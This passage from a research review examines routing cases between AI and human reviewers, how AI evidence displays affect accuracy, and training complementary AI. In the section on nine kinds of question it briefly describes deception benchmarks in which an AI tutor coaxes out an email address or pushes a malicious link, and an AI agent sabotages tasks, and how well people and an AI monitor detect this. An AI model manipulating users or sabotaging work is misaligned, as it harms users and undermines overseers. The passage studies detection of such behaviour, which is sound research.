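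Training and encouragement may matter as much as the tool. In the first month of Penda's rollout, officers with AI Consult left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how they compared with others. Unresolved serious alerts fell to about 20% of visits, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, so these improvements can't be attributed to coaching alone. The confidence intervals for the two error reductions also overlap.

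The later trial added no such incentives, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to see what the tool did in routine use. That may be one reason the tool's benefit to patients was uncertain. Learning may also have narrowed the difference between the trial's groups. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the AI's first check raised a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, which suggests they learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out. The trial began at the same network four days after the rollout study ended. If some officers in the trial's comparison group had used the tool before, they could have kept part of its benefit while counting as unassisted.

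## Dividing cases and choosing what people see

An AI that is more accurate than people on average may still be less accurate on some kinds of case. If an organisation can tell in advance which cases those are, it can send them to people and leave the rest to the AI. The organisation can also choose which parts of the AI's work people see, such as its answer, its reasons or only the documents it found.

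### How routing works

Routing by confidence takes four steps.

1. Collect cases with known answers, and have the AI and people answer all of them separately.
2. Record how confident the AI was in each answer.
3. Try different confidence thresholds on some of these cases. For each one, work out how often the system would be right if the AI decided every case above the threshold and people decided the rest. Keep the best threshold.
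4. Measure the system's accuracy at that threshold on the remaining cases.

The last step guards against luck, because with many thresholds to try, one is likely to look good by chance. The gain over the AI alone is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them).

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of all cases but on only 60% of the fifth in which it is least confident. If people are right on 80% of that fifth, routing those cases to them raises overall accuracy by 4 percentage points. If people also find those cases hard and are right on only 55% of them, routing lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, no matter how accurate people are on the other cases.

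Routing therefore works only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong and people's errors differ from the AI's. A single threshold uses only how confidence ranks the cases, so routing this way requires good discrimination but not good calibration. Guo and colleagues use the correlation between errors across all cases, but routing depends on how well people do on the cases where the AI is unsure.

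### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict. Online participants checked the same sentences without the AI, and each sentence received about five ratings.

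| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| Routing, people without help | 89.3% |
| Routing, people with evidence from the AI | 91.3% |

The router sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. People's majority answer was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, and people's 10.8-point lead on them accounts for the whole 1.6-point gain over the AI alone. The combination therefore achieved synergy even though the AI was more accurate than people on average.

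Some of that lead came from voting. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, about 4 points below the earlier majority vote. A company that could afford only one person per sentence would gain less.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its success, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. The gain probably isn't just luck, because the router beat the AI at a range of thresholds and scored 90.3% at the same threshold with ratings collected later. But those ratings covered the same sentences, so nobody has yet tested this router on new ones.

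### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. Nine groups each saw a different selection of the AI's output, and a tenth saw none. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
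|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. When the AI was right, people who saw its verdicts did best, but when it was wrong, they did far worse than people without any help. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit.

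People can adopt a verdict without reading anything else, whereas quotations require them to reach their own conclusion. Quotations can also be useful even when the AI has misread them. The search results alone made no detectable difference, although people spent longest on them, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They did no better than people without help, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

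The best display depends on which cases people receive. If people always reacted as the table shows, verdicts would help more than quotations whenever the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, so a company without a router might do better by showing verdicts. Once a router has removed the easy sentences, verdicts are much more likely to mislead people because the AI is wrong more often on the sentences that remain.

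The advantage of quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Of the nine displays, only quotations were significantly better than no help (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine comparisons could easily be luck.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but the AI's wrong verdicts still misled them. Bonuses seemed to help Shaw and Nave's participants, but they also got feedback, which may have mattered more than the money.

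### What happened when people got better

The 91.3% figure came from an extra round that was open to previous participants, so comparing it with 89.3% mixes the effect of the quotations with the effect of practice.

In a final round, Jain and colleagues ran the groups with and without help at the same time. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing scored 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so quotations added about 0.2 points for practised raters. On the 280 hard sentences, individuals who saw all the help, including verdicts and the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who had no help.

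Practised raters had presumably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little. A wrong verdict from the AI could still mislead them, and because they were now right more often on their own, it was more likely to replace a correct answer. An organisation that tests a display on new staff may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they have had practice.

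### Nine kinds of question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a project directed by Jain, tested routing on a much wider range of questions. The 1,886 items came from nine sources and included graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 400 online participants answered without the model's help.

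Xu and colleagues excluded one source on which the AI was right 98% of the time. They used 40% of the other items to choose thresholds for several routing rules, then tested the rules on the remaining 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of those items, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule was right on 69.3%, or 4 more items than the AI alone. The study was much too small to tell such a gain from chance.

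People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual router achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain over the AI alone.

The main reason is that people did slightly worse than the AI when it was unsure. The AI's confidence was especially low on 122 test items, compared with others from the same source. A majority of people were right on 35.2% of these items, and the AI was right on 37.7%, so sending all 122 to people would have lowered the system's accuracy. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people led by almost 11 points on the low-confidence sentences.

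The results for separate sources show where each requirement failed.

| Source | AI | Majority of people | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.2% | 44.3% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 19.3% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulation by an AI tutor) | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
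| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an AI agent) | 57.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

Three of the four extra right answers came from the fact-lookup task, the one most like DeepMind's. Routing gained 1.6 points on that task, the same as in the DeepMind study, although with only 180 items the exact match is a coincidence. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on the kind of task they share. When the AI's confidence is low, people with a search engine can check a fact, but most can't answer a graduate chemistry question.

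Dividing cases between people and the AI failed on the deception transcripts for a different reason. Across the deception sources, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUC of about 0.5), so recalibrating it couldn't help. This was despite people and the AI often making different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when the tutor was coaxing out someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. On SHADE-Arena, they disagreed about 60% of the time, which implies that people were right and the AI was wrong on roughly a fifth of the transcripts.

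A router could assign cases by type instead of by the AI's confidence, for example by sending possible social manipulation to people and suspicious code to the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest this after reading the items on which people and the AI disagreed. In most sources, people were right and the AI was wrong on only a handful of items, so the patterns need testing on new cases.

Other differences between the studies probably mattered less. Xu and colleagues tested their thresholds on separate items, which avoids an upward bias present in the DeepMind result, but that result held up with fresh ratings. They also counted at most three votes per item instead of about five, and their participants switched between unrelated tasks. Experts might have done much better on the science questions.

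### Two suggestions, or one piece of the question

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

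Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and 61% is a high rate of following a wrong AI, but it did not measurably reduce accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people were right 24.6% of the time with the suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people would have been wrong on these items anyway, and sometimes one of the two suggestions was right even though the AI's main answer wasn't. In the DeepMind study, people were more often right on their own, so wrong verdicts did more damage.

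For the other kind of help, the AI split each question into parts, answered those it was confident about, asked people to help with the rest, and combined the parts into a final answer. For example, a question about who held an office in the year of some other event splits naturally into a search for the year and a search for the officeholder. On the hardest fact lookups, this method scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone, though there were only 20 such questions.

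The method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The person or system dividing the work must therefore understand the purpose of the original question.

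### When to automate and when to assist

A router decides who answers, but it leaves open whether people should also see the AI's opinion on the cases they receive. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues work out both decisions from one curve, V(x). This is the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after an AI has put the probability that it is true at x. An AI with calibrated probabilities would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x) if it decided alone. The statement should therefore go to a person only when

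V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

To estimate the curve, they had 1,501 online participants check statements based on Wikipedia with the help of GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each was true. When GPT-4o was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI judge those statements and give people the ones in between.

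Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy and four others on new participants. The table omits one policy, which showed people only one of three values but was about as accurate as showing them exact probabilities for every statement.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
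| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| Routing, people don't see the AI's probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Routing, people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody checked. Routing beat both the AI alone and people with the AI's help, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability improved routing by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. People receive the statements that the AI is uncertain about, and its opinion is least useful on those.

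Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who see the AI's probability would be 1.7 points more accurate if they were not overconfident in their own information, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they stopped underusing the AI's information. A display that only persuades them that the AI is good would therefore barely improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to predict what would happen with a better AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, access to web search and had it judge 5,000 of the statements.

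| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The predicted accuracy gain from including people falls from 2.3 points to 0.4, allowing for rounding. People would still decide about one statement in seven, but on those they would be only about 3 points more accurate than Sol on average. If people decided every statement, the system would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone.

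These predictions have not been tested with people working with Sol. They assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities exactly as they did to GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o had no web access in the experiment, so when it was uncertain, people could often find the answer with a search. Sol has already searched, and more searching may not help with the statements on which it is still uncertain. If so, even 0.4 points is too optimistic. On the other hand, Sol's stated probabilities were often rounded, which makes it harder to pick out the statements on which people could help.

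Wrong or ambiguous labels also limit routing, because setting a router's threshold requires known answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that 12 came from such labels. If that share holds for all its supposed errors, Sol was wrong on only about 5% of the statements. Reliable labels get harder to obtain as AI becomes more accurate than the people who write them.

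### Prompts that make people think first

When people must review everything, a designer can try to make them think before they accept the AI's work by adding interruptions that researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. In a common version, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In others, they answer a question about the AI's work.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

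People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if question. But none of the three groups differed significantly from the group without a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though the group that answered it accepted the most faulty work, so asking users which prompt they like is a poor way to choose one.

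Another of the paper's analyses conflicts with the raw figures, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, this analysis gives that group only 0.45 times the odds of accurate feedback that the group without a prompt had. It also shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues may have reversed the codes for right and wrong, in which case the 0.45 would be evidence in favour of the prompt. The paper therefore only weakly supports either conclusion.

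Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which forcing functions did reduce over-reliance but often annoyed users. An employer would still need to check how often such a prompt makes people reject good work, since a very accurate AI produces far more good work than bad.

### Training an AI on what people lack

Developers usually train an AI to make as few errors as possible when it works alone. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) instead sets the goal of minimising errors in the final decision, which a person makes by combining the AI's recommendation with their own judgement. Under this goal, improving the AI helps little on cases that people already get right, and much more on those they get wrong.

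Moehring proposes, with a similar aim, training AI on what people tend to miss, even if the AI scores worse alone. Wharton Human AI Research adds that this would also keep people from counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

Whether it is worth using a less accurate AI to avoid shared mistakes depends on how people handle disagreements with it. Suppose the person in the 100-case example can work with either the original AI, which is right on 90 cases, or one that is right on 86 but never makes the same mistake as the person.

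| Who is right at first | Original AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 66 |
| Only the AI | 16 | 20 |
| Only the person | 6 | 14 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |

The complementary AI raises the ceiling on the team's accuracy from 96 to 100. But if the person still adopts three quarters of the correct answers that only the AI gives, and keeps half of the correct answers that only they give, the team's score falls from 89 to 88. The team scores higher with the complementary AI only if the person keeps more than 62.5% of the correct answers that only they give. If they kept 80%, the team would score about 92 with the complementary AI and 91 with the original.

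In many of the earlier experiments, people kept most of their own right answers. But they also rejected many of the AI's right answers, and a complementary AI disagrees with people more often. In the example, disagreements rise from 22 cases to 34. Users who see the AI make mistakes on cases they find easy may also stop following its advice on the cases where they need it.

None of the experiments described so far trained an AI this way, trained or chose a more accurate one, and tested both with real users. What users need from the AI would also change over time, because the DeepMind raters soon learned much of what the AI's quotations had given them. An organisation that can route cases also needs an accurate AI for the cases nobody will check, so a complementary AI makes most sense as a second system for the cases people receive.

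Changing the display takes fewer resources than training another model. DeepMind used the same AI to produce the quotations and the verdicts. The quotations gave inexperienced raters some of what they lacked without lowering the AI's own accuracy.
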